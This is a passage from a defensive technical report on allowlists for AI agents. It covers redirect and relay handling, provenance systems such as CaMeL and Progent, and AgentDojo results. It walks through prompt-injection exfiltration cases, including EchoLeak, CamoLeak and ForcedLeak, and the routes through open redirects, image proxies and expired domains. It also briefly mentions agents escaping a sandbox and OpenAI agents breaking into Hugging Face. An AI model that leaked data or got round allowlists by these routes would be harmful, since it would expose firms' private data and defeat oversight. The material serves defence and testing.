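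Allowing only the exact host would not limit the assistant to the price list, because all of Google's customers use the same host. A decrypting proxy could allow only GET requests for that spreadsheet's path, which contains a long identifier. If the firm's proxy can't apply path rules, a colleague can download the spreadsheet whenever Fenwick announces new prices and save it where the assistant can read it.

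## Redirects and allowed servers that pass requests onward

Approving one exact host, such as Northgate's storage account, controls only where a request goes first. The approved server may redirect the agent's software to another address or contact that address itself.

### How a request leaves an approved domain

An HTTP redirect is a reply that gives a new address instead of a page. It has a code in the 300s, such as 301 for a permanent move or 302 for a temporary one, and a Location line with the new address. Browsers and most fetching software then request that address without asking anyone. Websites often use redirects, for instance when a page moves.

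An open redirect is a page that forwards visitors to any address named in its URL. Companies usually create one by accident while building something useful, such as a page that counts clicks on newsletter links. Suppose Northgate has a page like this, and injected text gets the office assistant to open the following address:

```
https://northgate.example/go?to=https://outsider.test/delivery
```

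1. The fetch tool reads the host, northgate.example, finds it on the list and allows the call.
2. Northgate's server replies with code 302 and gives the address at outsider.test.
3. The tool's software requests that address.
4. The outsider's server logs the full URL, including anything the model added to the end, such as the firm's bank balance.
5. The outsider's page goes back to the model as the result of a look-up on Northgate's site, and it may contain more injected text.

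Exact matching doesn't help here, because the host in step 1 really is Northgate's. The mistake is failing to check the list again before step 3.

Redirected uploads can leak more, because codes 307 and 308 tell the software to repeat the same request at the new address, including any file in it. If the software copies all the headers, it can also send access keys, so it should drop the keys whenever the host changes.

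### A search engine on ChatGPT's trusted list

The security company Tenable found that `url_safe`, ChatGPT's old check on links and images, always accepted bing.com. Bing's search results link to each site through a bing.com address that forwards the reader there, so anyone whose site appears in Bing has such an address. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) calls this "essentially an open redirect as a service".

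Nobody can alter Bing's links, so the model couldn't write private data into them. But Tenable's *HackedGPT* explains that the choice of links could still reveal data, much as the order of visits to Rehberger's 36 pages does.

Tenable reported the problem on December 10, 2024, asked for an update six times, and published its advisory while the flaw was still open. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, an advisory on a flaw it reported in April 2025, OpenAI improved the check. Even so, one of the GPT-5 demonstrations Tenable published in November 2025 relied on the Bing links.

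OpenAI now cites redirects as one reason to compare the whole URL with a crawler's records instead of trusting well-known domains. That test also has to cover the redirect's destination, because a redirect link can itself be a public URL.

### Three ways to handle a redirect

Fetching software can check only the first URL, check every address along the way (each step is called a hop), or return the new address to the model without following the redirect. In the last case the model has to make a second tool call, which goes through the allowlist too. The table assumes that northgate.example and invoices.northgate.example are both on the list.

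| Where the redirect leads | Check the first URL only | Check every hop | Refuse and return the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoices.northgate.example | Follows | Follows | Allows a second call |
| Northgate's new domain, not yet on the list | Follows | Blocks | Blocks the second call or asks a person |
| outsider.test | Follows, wrong | Blocks | Blocks the second call |
| The firm's accounting server | Follows, wrong | Blocks | Blocks the second call |

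Checking only the first URL is unsafe for an agent that reads text from strangers. Checking every hop and refusing redirects give the same protection if the list is strict. Checking every hop is faster and doesn't involve the model. Refusing redirects is better when a person approves new hosts, because that person sees where the request is going before it is sent.

Both of the safer policies sometimes block legitimate work. GitHub, for example, redirects downloads of a program's release files to a storage host under githubusercontent.com. The firm has to approve that host too, even though other GitHub users can publish there.

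The check at each redirect should repeat everything in the first check, including the path rules and the refusal of private addresses. If an entry allows only Fenwick's spreadsheet on docs.google.com, a redirect to a form on the same host has to fail. The open-source agent tool in docs.rs' *oy-cli 0.10.5* runs its own code at each redirect. It stops after ten redirects, refuses anything other than a web address, and reads the new host and port each time. The limit of ten prevents endless loops but not leaks, because a single redirect can leak data.

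#### What current tools document

WebFetch, Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages, doesn't follow redirects to a different host. According to Anthropic, it returns the original and new URLs as text, and Claude needs a second call to open the new one. It follows redirects within the same host automatically, according to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), an outside developer's description.

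This design depends on the second decision including a real check of the new address. WebFetch normally asks the user before opening a domain that no rule covers. In `bypassPermissions` mode it doesn't ask, so Claude can open the new address unless a rule for that domain or Anthropic's safety check stops it. A firm that runs Claude Code unattended in this mode would get little more protection than if the tool had followed the redirect.

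Answering the prompt can also approve more than the user intended. The option to stop asking about a domain saves a permanent rule, which also applies to the sandbox for shell commands. A user who only wanted Claude to read a redirected page has then let scripts connect to that domain too. Approving a single fetch avoids this. Adding a domain to the sandbox's own list doesn't affect WebFetch.

Anthropic's web fetch tool for developers has a domain list, but its main documentation page doesn't mention redirects. A developer who relies on the list should test how the tool handles them.

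### Why the network proxy sees the second address

When software inside the agent's environment follows a redirect to outsider.test, it has to open a new connection to that host. An egress proxy checks the host's name against the allowlist and refuses the connection because the name isn't there. The check doesn't depend on what caused the request, so it would also catch a forwarding script or tag inside the page, which a check on HTTP codes would miss. That matters for agents that use a real browser, since a browser runs such scripts.

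A check on the tool's argument can't do this because it runs once, before the first request. But it can explain a refusal to the model and compare the address with the user's task, so the firm should have both checks. It should treat a proxy refusal right after a visit to an approved site as a possible open redirect and, if the site belongs to a supplier, tell the supplier.

The proxy still misses redirects followed by WebFetch in Claude Code or by tools on the model provider's servers, since that traffic bypasses it. Anthropic does apply the firm's egress allowlist to the fetch tool in a version of Claude Desktop that runs on other companies' model services.

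The proxy also permits a redirect from one approved host to another. If docs.google.com is on the list, an open redirect on Northgate's site can still lead to a stranger's Google form. Removing shared domains from the list prevents this.

### Servers that make the request themselves

Some approved servers, called relays in this report, fetch other addresses for whoever asks. An image proxy downloads pictures from other sites and passes them on. Preview services open links, and translators fetch a page and return it in another language. Caches and mirrors fetch a copy when they don't have one stored.

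With a redirect, the agent's software makes the second request, so the firm can check it. When an allowed server relays a request, it makes the second request from its own network, so the firm's proxy handles only the connection to that approved host. Checking every hop doesn't help because the agent's side has only one.

#### EchoLeak: a preview service

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak internal data, without the employee clicking anything. They called the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs it from published accounts.

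Copilot's content security policy allowed images only from certain domains, mostly Microsoft's own. One of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched external URLs for the caller. SC Media quotes a Microsoft employee explaining that Teams uses the service to fetch and cache external images for link previews. The browser contacted Microsoft's server, as the policy allowed, and that server contacted the attacker's.

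Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on June 11. The company said that customers didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence of real attacks. Reddy and Gujral also report that Copilot now removes embedded images and some kinds of links from outside content before the model reads it.

Removing them blocks one attack route, but a similar relay later caused another leak. The Cloud Security Alliance describes SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise version that attackers could exploit if the victim clicked a link. This time the policy allowed Bing's image search, which also fetched outside addresses from its own servers. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, critical and fixed it.

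Reddy and Gujral recommend approving only the first-party sites an application needs, without wildcards. That is good advice, but it might not have excluded Teams or Bing, since Microsoft owns both. Whoever approves a site should also check whether it will fetch an address the caller supplies.

#### CamoLeak: a signed image proxy

GitHub Copilot Chat answers questions about code. In 2024 GitHub fixed an earlier leak in the VS Code version by blocking images from untrusted domains, as Willison noted at the time in *GitHub Copilot Chat*. The version on GitHub's website had a similar restriction and trusted GitHub's own image proxy, Camo.

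Camo lets a project's description show pictures from other sites without the reader's browser contacting those sites. It's more restrictive than the Teams service was. GitHub signs each address that Camo will fetch, and Camo rejects any address without a valid signature, so the model can't make up a new address that contains private data.

In June 2025 a researcher at Legit Security found that this wasn't enough. A signature proves that GitHub approved an address, but anyone can get GitHub to sign addresses on their own server beforehand. The model can then reveal data through which signed images it displays, just as it did through its choice of Bing links. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10 and reports that GitHub fixed it by August 14 by turning off all images in Copilot Chat.

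An assistant that explains code rarely needs images from strangers' servers, so GitHub lost little by turning them off. This also removed the route altogether, so GitHub didn't have to find every way the proxy could be misused.

CamoLeak also casts doubt on Reddy and Gujral's recommendation of a signed image proxy with expiring addresses. They rate it as a full defence against the gap that EchoLeak used, but they ran no experiments. A signature helps only if outsiders can't obtain one for their own server. Expiry would have made the attacker renew the signatures, but it would hardly have stopped the attack.

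### Limiting what an approved server can reach

If the list includes a relay, the agent can in effect reach everything the relay can reach. A firm therefore has to limit an approved server's outbound connections as well as the agent's. If it can't, it should assume the server can reach the whole internet and leave it off the list. Willison (2025) makes a similar point about Anthropic's domain list, which he considers strong protection as long as the listed domains "absolutely cannot" be used to leak data.

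Recent incidents suggest that relays will keep appearing in unexpected places. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers found a way to get data out of Vercel Sandbox, a tool for running code in isolation, through an approved server that could itself contact an unapproved one. One of the researchers compared the risk to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

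The right repair depends on what the relay does:

| Relay | Repair by whoever runs it | Repair by the firm that approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Image proxy | Download each picture when somebody publishes the page, and serve only that copy | Show no outside images in the agent's answers |
| Preview service | Fetch only links that people have posted, and refuse addresses from other callers | Turn previews off and approve only hosts that store images |
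| Translator | Accept text instead of web addresses | Send it text, and block the page-translation function |
| Cache or archive | Return an error for a page it hasn't stored | Allow only the paths that read stored copies |
| Package mirror | Fetch only approved packages, from fixed registries | Run the mirror behind its own egress allowlist |
| Search engine links | Give the final address in the results | Check the final address, not the search engine's link |

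If an image proxy contacts the original site each time somebody views a picture, the site's owner can learn what the agent displayed. If the proxy instead downloads the picture once, before the agent has read any private data, later views send no outside request. The proxy must also reject any address with extra text after the signed part, because otherwise a small change to the address could make it fetch the picture again.

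A translation service that accepts web addresses can fetch almost any page and return it under its own domain, so an allowlist that includes the service lets the agent read almost any page. If the office assistant needs a German supplier's delivery terms in English, it can open the page directly from the supplier's approved domain and send the text to a translation service that doesn't fetch anything. The firm still has to trust that service with the text it receives.

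Some services combine a cache with an ordinary fetcher. A web archive, for instance, may offer a function that saves a page on request by immediately contacting the page's server. A GET-only rule may not block this function, so the firm needs a path rule that excludes it. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode avoids such live requests by reading only stored pages.

Package mirrors need particular care because a firm that runs its own may assume it's safe. The mirror usually has more network access than the agent, and an attacker would want that access. It should be able to connect only to the registries it copies and any storage hosts to which they redirect downloads. It shouldn't have a route to the accounting server. The agent also must not be able to change the mirror's settings, since adding a new source would in effect add an entry to the allowlist.

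Model APIs can also pass requests onward. Anthropic's fetch tool accepts URLs that appear in the user's message, and a script that calls the API writes that message, so the rule that stops Claude from making up URLs doesn't restrict the script. A firm whose sandboxed code needs a model API should turn off web tools for the code's API key, or have a decrypting proxy reject requests that ask for them.

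Operators often harden relays to protect their own networks. Reddy and Gujral suggest that proxies refuse private addresses, bare numeric addresses and long chains of redirects, and limit the size and duration of replies. These rules don't stop a relay from sending data to outsider.test, which has an ordinary public address, so the relay also needs a list of permitted destinations.

### Testing an entry

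The firm can test its redirect handling with two web hosts of its own, one on the allowlist and one not. It sets up a page on the listed host that redirects to the unlisted one, then asks the assistant to open that page. If a request appears in the unlisted host's log, the software followed the redirect without checking it against the allowlist.

A tester can use the same unlisted host to find relays. For each approved service that accepts a web address, the tester asks the service to fetch a made-up page on that host, using the functions available to the agent. If the host's log shows a visit from the service, the allowlist entry permits more than it appears to. An empty log is weaker evidence, because the service may have other functions that nobody tried, or may fetch the page later. It helps to wait a day before reading the log, and to repeat the test when the service adds features.

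## Where the entries come from and how they go out of date

An allowlist check can only be as good as the entries on the list. A firm can fill its list in four ways: an administrator writes it in advance, software builds it from past contacts and payments, software takes destinations from the user's current request, or software asks a person to approve each new destination when the agent needs it.

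| Source of entries | Who could plant a false entry | A legitimate task it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's fixed list | Someone who fools the administrator or gets into their account | Paying the first invoice from a new supplier |
| Past contacts and payments | Anyone who can add to the history | Answering a new customer |
| The user's current request | Whoever wrote an address that the user copies into it | "Pay this bill", where only the bill gives the account |
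| Approval at the moment of use | Anyone who can make a request look routine | Work at night, until somebody answers |

An administrator's list is the hardest for an outsider to influence, because people rarely edit it, and seldom during an urgent task. But it always permits every entry, whatever the user has asked for.

An allowlist built from past activity is vulnerable if strangers can add to that history, as they do in address poisoning on blockchains. Email has the same weakness if the software counts everyone who has written to the firm, because a stranger can then join the list by sending one message. The software should count only addresses that a person at the firm has written to. It should also ignore the agent's own mail, or one email to a wrong address would make that address a known contact.

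Allowlist entries taken from the user's current request fit the task most closely and expire when it ends. An outsider can influence them only through the user's text, for example when the user copies an address out of a fake email. If an incoming email triggers the assistant without a user, that email isn't a request from the firm, and the software must not take approved destinations from it.

Approval at the moment of use never blocks a task for good. However, the person approving usually relies on the agent's explanation, which the agent may have taken from an attacker's email.

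The firm is best protected if a destination has to be both on the fixed list and in the request. When the user asks the assistant to pay Northgate, the assistant can pay no other supplier. If either the list or the request were enough by itself, a thief would need to corrupt only one of them.

### First contact

None of this helps much with a new supplier. When Fenwick Labels first wrote to the firm, it was not on any list or in any history. A user could have asked the assistant to reply to Fenwick, but would probably have copied the address from Fenwick's own email. At that point, everything the firm knew about Fenwick came from the company itself or from someone impersonating it.

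Software can't solve this because the firm has no independent source to check against yet. Somebody has to find one, such as a phone number from a company register or a signed contract. Until then, a person has to decide whether to send each of the assistant's drafts to Fenwick.

### Tracking where a destination came from

Provenance is the record of where a value came from, such as the user's request or an email the agent has read. An ordinary allowlist checks only the text of an address. A provenance rule also checks its origin, so it might accept an address the user typed but refuse the same address if the agent found it on a web page. The four research systems below either track provenance or use another method to limit how outside content can change the permitted destinations.

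#### CaMeL: a label on every value

CaMeL divides the work between two language models (Garby, Gordon and Sands, *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, 2026). A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program that makes the tool calls, but it never reads outside content directly. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages and returns values from them, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and attaches a label to every value.

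The labels record a value's sources and permitted readers. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for checking CaMeL's programs before they run, explains that values from the user count as trusted, while values from tools may or may not.

Suppose a user asks the office assistant to answer Northgate's latest question and gives billing@northgate.example as the address. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the question, and sends a reply to the address in the request. Hidden text in the email can distort the extracted question, but it can't add a second message, because the program is already written, or change the recipient, which came from the user. If the program had taken the recipient from the email, the address would have reached the sending tool labeled as untrusted, and a rule there could have blocked it.

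According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL by default rejects any tool call whose arguments contain untrusted data, even indirectly. That would also block the reply to Northgate, since its text draws on Northgate's question. The firm would want a looser rule that requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted data in the body.

The labels are reliable only where the tracking works. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL raises a variable's label when the program changes the variable, but not when the program leaves it unchanged, even though that can also reveal a secret. Their example concerns a customer's bank balance. The same gap could presumably let an email influence which of two trusted recipients gets a message without affecting the label.

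Another gap appears when one agent delegates to another. If each agent runs its own copy of CaMeL, the first can write an address from a stranger's email into its instruction to the second. The second agent cannot tell that address from one the user supplied. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) proposes an interpreter that covers both agents. It forbids instructions that depend on any tool's output and passes values from tools separately, with their labels attached.

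#### Progent: a policy that can shrink by itself but not grow

Progent doesn't label values. It limits the tool calls an agent may make during a task and controls how that limit can change. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's task and writes a policy, which is a set of rules about tools and their arguments. At this stage it has seen no outside content.
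2. Ordinary code compares each tool call with the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose an updated policy.
4. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If there is none, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

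An update from policy P to P′ is automatic only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. Replacing one recipient with another therefore counts as an expansion, even though the number of recipients stays the same. Earlier, the paper more loosely describes an update as an expansion only if the new set is strictly larger. A developer who followed that wording would let an attacker swap recipients.

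In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools to read mail and post messages, a change that needs approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, an automatic update restricts posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this leads the model to propose adding a sending tool, the solver flags the proposal.

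Both the useful expansion and the harmful one come from emails. The solver can prove that each adds a permission, but not which one the user would want, so the protection depends on who approves them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text in a tool's result may lead the model to relax its own limits. The solver's check addresses this problem if a careful person reviews expansions, but not if the firm has set Progent to approve them automatically, as Shi and colleagues did in most of their experiments to simulate a careless user.

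A firm can also write fixed rules that apply to every task, and it has to choose their form carefully. Progent applies the fixed rules first and consults the task's policy only if they neither allow nor forbid the call. If the firm wrote its payee list as an "allow" rule, the assistant could pay any listed supplier during any task, and an unlisted account would go on to the task's policy, which might permit it. In Progent's notation, the safer version looks like this:

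```
forbid send_money when { not (recipient in ["Northgate's IBAN", "Fenwick's IBAN"]) }
```

This rules out every other account in every task and leaves the task's policy to choose between the two suppliers.

#### Environment Steering: tool calls as rows in a database

*Environment Steering* stores the task, the inputs to each tool and the results as tables in a database. It treats a tool call as a proposal to add a row to one of these tables. A rule can require a value in the new row to match one in an earlier row, such as the recipient in the user's request.

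A language model copies the exact names, addresses and limits from the request into a table. A model then writes rules that refer to this table. The researchers corrected a small set of rules by hand and used them as examples for the rest. When the request authorises no payment, the rule allows transfers only to a dummy recipient that matches no real account, so every transfer fails.

After a refusal, the agent receives an explanation and the names of the tables it may take the value from. It must retry with a database query that selects the value from those tables, so the software can check the value's origin without relying on the agent's account.

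#### ActGov: a fixed set of origins

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to classify each argument and ordinary code to decide whether the call goes ahead. The model assigns the argument a role from a short list, which includes payee and calendar participant, and an origin, such as a target the user named, a trusted document belonging to the task, injected content, or the model's own invention. Fixed rules set which origins are acceptable for each role, and the code can allow the call, block it, or send it to a person.

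In ActGov, a model drafts these rules before the system goes into use, working from descriptions of the tools, ordinary tasks and past attacks. A solver searches for cases where the rules would break a stated safety requirement, and administrators review the result. The rules are then frozen, and evidence from attacks may only tighten them.

One of its rules requires approval for any argument the model made up. That rule would suit the AI Village's agents, which invented most of the addresses they wrote to.

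The classification is the weak point because injected text may lead the model to label an outsider's account as part of the user's request, even though the text can't rewrite the rules. Ordinary code could catch this by searching the request for the account number before accepting the label.

### When the request names the destination

*Environment Steering* argues that when the user's request names a destination, a rule requiring the tool call to use exactly that destination is sufficient to prevent leaks. Its reasoning is that the user is trustworthy and wrote the request before the agent read anything else, so any private data that injected text gets into the message reaches someone the user chose and not the attacker. The paper therefore instructs the rule-writing model not to search message bodies for secrets, since such a search would also block legitimate messages that contain one.

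This is a good argument, but it applies only to an email's main recipient, which is the only one the system checks. The system's rules can't compare fields that hold several addresses, such as Cc and Bcc, so a blind copy to the attacker would get through. The firm can close this gap with an email tool that accepts a single recipient and no copies.

The argument also depends on private data having no other way out. If the request names no website, the instructions call for no rule on web addresses, because following links is a normal part of browsing. Private data could then leave in a URL even if the email rule works perfectly. Another layer is supposed to handle web visits.

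This also assumes that the model copies the right address into the table. If the user writes "forward the message from stranger@outsider.test to Jo", the request contains an address that the agent must not write to, and a model that mistook the sender for the recipient would authorise the outsider.

Finally, the argument is about leaks. A message that cancels the Northgate order satisfies the rule as long as it goes to Northgate.

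### "Pay this bill"

Now suppose the user uploads a bill and asks the assistant to pay it. The request names no account, so a rule that relies only on the request blocks the payment. For such tasks, *Environment Steering* requires the account number to appear in the bill that the agent has read. A language model then judges whether somebody planted the number there through a prompt injection. Simplified, the rule is:

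```
source: the bill          destination: the transfer
require: the bill's text contains the transfer's account number
require: a model judges that the number was not injected
```

The text comparison stops the agent from inventing an account number or taking one from an unrelated email. It can also block a genuine bill if the software doesn't first put both numbers in a standard format, because printed IBANs usually have spaces.

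The comparison doesn't protect against an account number that the attacker wrote in the bill. The defence then depends on the judging model, which may recognise a hidden order to pay someone else. But a forged bill with the thief's account at the bottom contains no such order, so the model may find nothing wrong.

Progent has a less obvious weakness here. If the request doesn't name an account, the first policy may let the assistant pay any account. Restricting payments to the account in the bill then counts as narrowing the policy, so Progent would apply the update automatically, even if the account belonged to a thief. The guarantee still holds because the assistant gained no permission, but the original permission was too wide. A person should review any first policy that leaves the payee open, or the policy should allow no transfer until the assistant has read the bill, so that adding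 the account needs approval.

Based on the systems' descriptions, the next table shows how each of the four would handle a bill that appears to come from Northgate. The last row adds the payee list that ties each supplier to an account already on file.

| Check | Genuine bill | Genuine bill with a thief's account in hidden text | Forged bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's default | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
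| Progent, any payee allowed at first | Pays | May pay the thief | Pays the thief |
| Progent, payee added after reading | Asks a person | Asks a person | Asks a person |
| *Environment Steering* | Pays | Pays the thief only if the judging model is fooled | Probably pays the thief |
| ActGov | Pays if its rules tie the payee to the bill | Pays the thief only if the model mislabels the account | Probably pays the thief |
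| Payee list with accounts on file | Pays | Refuses the thief's account | Refuses the thief's account |

CaMeL is safe here because it doesn't pay even the genuine bill. The payee list is the only check that allows the genuine payment and blocks both thefts, because the bill counts as evidence of what the firm owes and to whom, but not of where the money should go. This works for Northgate only because somebody confirmed the account earlier. A person still has to check the first bill from an unknown company.

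Uploaded files need their own label because, like text pasted into a user's message, they can contain words the user didn't write. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends tagging uploads with their provenance.

### ForcedLeak: an approved domain that anyone could buy

An entry can be correct when somebody adds it and dangerous a year later. This happened to Salesforce, whose Agentforce product gives companies AI agents that work with their customer records. A domain on Salesforce's allowlist expired, and researchers at Noma Security were able to receive customer details through it. They called the flaw ForcedLeak.

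The attack began with Web-to-Lead, a feature that lets a company collect enquiries through a public form. An outsider could hide instructions in an enquiry. When an employee later asked the agent about it, the agent would look up customers' email addresses and leak them through the URL of an image in its answer.

Salesforce's content security policy should have kept the employee's browser from requesting that image. But the policy allowed my-salesforce-cms.com, and Noma, quoted by Salesforce Ben, found that the domain had expired and was available to buy. The matching rule worked as designed. The name looks like one of Salesforce's own, so someone reviewing only the list would have had little reason to question it.

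Noma told Salesforce about the vulnerability on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce introduced a fix on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce took back the lapsed domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, began checking its agents' output against a list of trusted URLs. The check closes a route for leaking data through the agents' answers, but the new list needs the same upkeep as the old one, because a lapsed domain on it would create the same weakness.

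In August 2026 The Hacker News' *Domain Security* page carried a report that criminals had spent nearly $7 million on expired domains to inherit their visitors and reputation, so they could send people to scams and malware. Whoever buys an expired domain also inherits its place on any allowlist.

### Keeping the list current

Software can catch many lapsed domains, because public registration records show when a domain's current registration began and when it will end. The software should warn somebody when an approved domain is about to expire, and block the entry if the registration began after the firm approved it. Some expired domains pass to a new owner without a new start date, so a change of registrar or name servers should also prompt a review. Northgate is responsible for its own registration, so a warning about it should lead to a phone call.

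Other kinds of entry can go out of date in ways that registration records don't show. A cloud storage name may become available to another customer after Northgate closes its account, and a mailbox at a supplier may pass to a new employee. These entries therefore need a review date.

Each entry should therefore record its owner, why the firm needs it, how somebody confirmed it, and when it expires. The owner should be a person who knows the supplier, since an IT administrator can't tell whether the firm still buys labels from Fenwick. When the owner leaves, the entry should pass to a named colleague or lapse.

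The expiry date should suit the job. An entry for a one-off quote might last two weeks, and one for Northgate a year. The software should warn the owner before an entry expires. After that, it should send requests to a person instead of rejecting them. Otherwise staff may first learn that an entry has expired from an unpaid invoice, and they will respond by setting every date as far ahead as they can.

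#### Blocked requests and unused entries

The log of blocked requests helps to find missing entries and to spot possible attacks, and these purposes can conflict. The log should record the blocked address and the command, as Copilot's warnings do, along with the user's task and, if the software tracks it, where the address came from. An unfamiliar address from an email that the assistant had just read suggests a prompt injection, while separate requests from three colleagues for the same delivery company's website suggest a missing entry.

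A high number of blocked attempts is a poor reason to approve a destination, because injected text can make an agent try the same address fifty times. It's better to count the separate requests in which users named the destination. The log of blocked attempts also needs protection, since a blocked URL may contain the data that the allowlist stopped the agent from sending. If an agent reads the log to suggest new entries, it also reads text that attackers wrote.

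A log of allowed requests shows which entries nobody uses. Removing them matters because an attacker could take over or misuse any of them. The 2016 study of content security policies found that short lists were much safer than long ones. A firm could propose removing an entry after 90 days without use and let its owner object. For example, the owner of the tax authority's entry would probably object if the assistant needs it for one return a year.

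#### Out of the agent's reach

All four research systems rely on the assumption that an attacker can't change the rules. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker can't control ActGov's deployed policies. The assumption fails if the list is a file in a folder the agent can write to, or a setting that the agent's login can change.

Indirect routes into an allowlist are easier to miss. A firm might keep its payee list on a protected server but rebuild it every night from a supplier spreadsheet that the office assistant updates. The firm should trace each list back to its source data and make sure the agent can't edit that data. The agent may propose an entry, but a person should make the change with a login the agent doesn't have, and the software should notify the entry's owner.

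### Approval fatigue

Approval handles everything the other sources can't, but using it for every doubtful case causes approval fatigue, in which people confirm requests without reading them. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, write that people tend to ignore such confirmations in practice. This helps attackers both because the person stops protecting the firm and because the log still shows that somebody approved the payment.

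When Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, 6% of policy updates were expansions that required approval, and they conclude that involving a person adds little burden. But the percentage is kept down by counting updates that change nothing as narrowings. The burden also depends on the number of requests. If the office assistant handled 40 tasks a day with five updates each, a 6% rate would mean 12 requests for approval a day. One person could read 12 requests with care, but probably not the 120 that a firm with ten such assistants would produce.

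The 6% figure measures how often the software prompts users for approval, so it doesn't show how well they judge those requests. In most of the experiments, the software approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who wrongly approves an expansion or gives a vague task can leave the agent with more permission than it needs.

Asking only about riskier actions would reduce the number of prompts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes sorting actions into tiers and requiring explicit confirmation only in the upper ones. Under this scheme, a change within the user's own environment, such as moving a file to a shared folder, would need a quick confirmation if any argument came from an untrusted source. But outsiders may have access to a shared folder, which shows how hard the sorting is. The firm should sort actions by who can read or receive the result, whatever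 the tool is called.

Some requests shouldn't reach a person. If a supplier's email tells the assistant to pay an account that isn't on file, the software can refuse and report it, as with the stranger's request to forward mail to an auditor. New suppliers can wait for a daily review, when somebody checks several together and has time to make phone calls.

The prompts that remain should show where the details came from. A request to approve a payment to Fenwick Labels is more useful if it says that the account number came from an email received that morning, that the user's request didn't contain it, and that the firm has never paid that account. With only "Approve payment to Fenwick Labels?", it's too easy to say yes. Ordinary code should write those facts, because the agent's explanation may repeat what the attacker wrote.

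A firm can measure approval fatigue by adding a few fake requests to the queue each month, with payments switched off for them, and counting how many the approver catches. If the approver misses most of them, the firm should cut the number of approval prompts before it relies on approval for new payees.

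## What tests show about protection and cost

A firm can use fake requests to test how carefully its approver reads. Researchers mostly test the rules themselves with AgentDojo, which simulates a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel service, and an office's email, calendar and files. The agent gets working tools in each simulation, but none of them touches a real account.

The benchmark pairs every ordinary task in a setting with every attacker goal in that setting. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which gives 144 pairs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports 949 pairs across the four settings. One pair is the case of the bill whose file contained an instruction to pay a stranger. After the run, ordinary code usually checks the simulated bank to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it paid the stranger.

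These tests produce two main scores. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Most studies also report utility under attack, the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when the planted text is present.

AgentDojo has no person who can approve a payment, so when an allowlist refuses one, the task usually fails. At a real firm, the refusal might only delay the payment until somebody phones the supplier. The benchmark therefore overstates how often a list would make tasks fail at firms that have someone to ask, and it leaves out the time that person spends checking.

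### Payee lists

In Kodathala's banking test, an exact payee list helped to block all seven calls that served the attacker. But benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks completed, fell from 100% to 80% on both models because the gateway refused one legitimate first payment to a new payee. A 20-point drop from one refusal implies that there were only five ordinary tasks. Fable 5 also lost 20 points under spotlighting, a defence that blocks no calls but marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. A difference of one task may therefore be chance.

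The security result is equally weak evidence, because no attack succeeded without a defence either. Even if an attack worked 10% of the time, 20 trials would show no successes about 12% of the time. Fable 5 also had a perfect security score but completed none of the users' tasks under attack, with or without a defence.

*NOMOS* tests the rules better because its agent ran on gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open-weight model that often obeys planted instructions. The researchers ran every banking pair twice, for 288 attacked runs, and each ordinary task three times, for 48 runs without an attack. They also ran the defences that come with AgentDojo and the version of Progent in which a model writes a policy for each request.

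| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Spotlighting | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't seem to need | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS gate | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

In 122 of the 288 runs, the agent tried to pay the attacker's account or set the attacker's password. The gate blocked every such call, which is why the last row shows zero. The researchers then tried planted text that also claimed the account holder had approved the change and already knew the payee. The agent attempted the attacker's call in 61 of 144 runs, and the gate blocked all of those too, because it takes its facts only from the user's messages and tool results.

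The gate's effect on benign utility is less certain. The drop from 79.2% to 70.8% is four fewer completed tasks out of 48, and the gate refused only three calls in those runs. Two were payments of a genuine bill, and the third was a refund the agent had mistakenly addressed to the user's own account. The rest of the difference comes from runs in which the gate refused nothing. With only 16 different tasks, the data fit anything from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 2. The gap in benign utility between the gate and Progent could also be chance.

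#### "Pay the bill, like last month"

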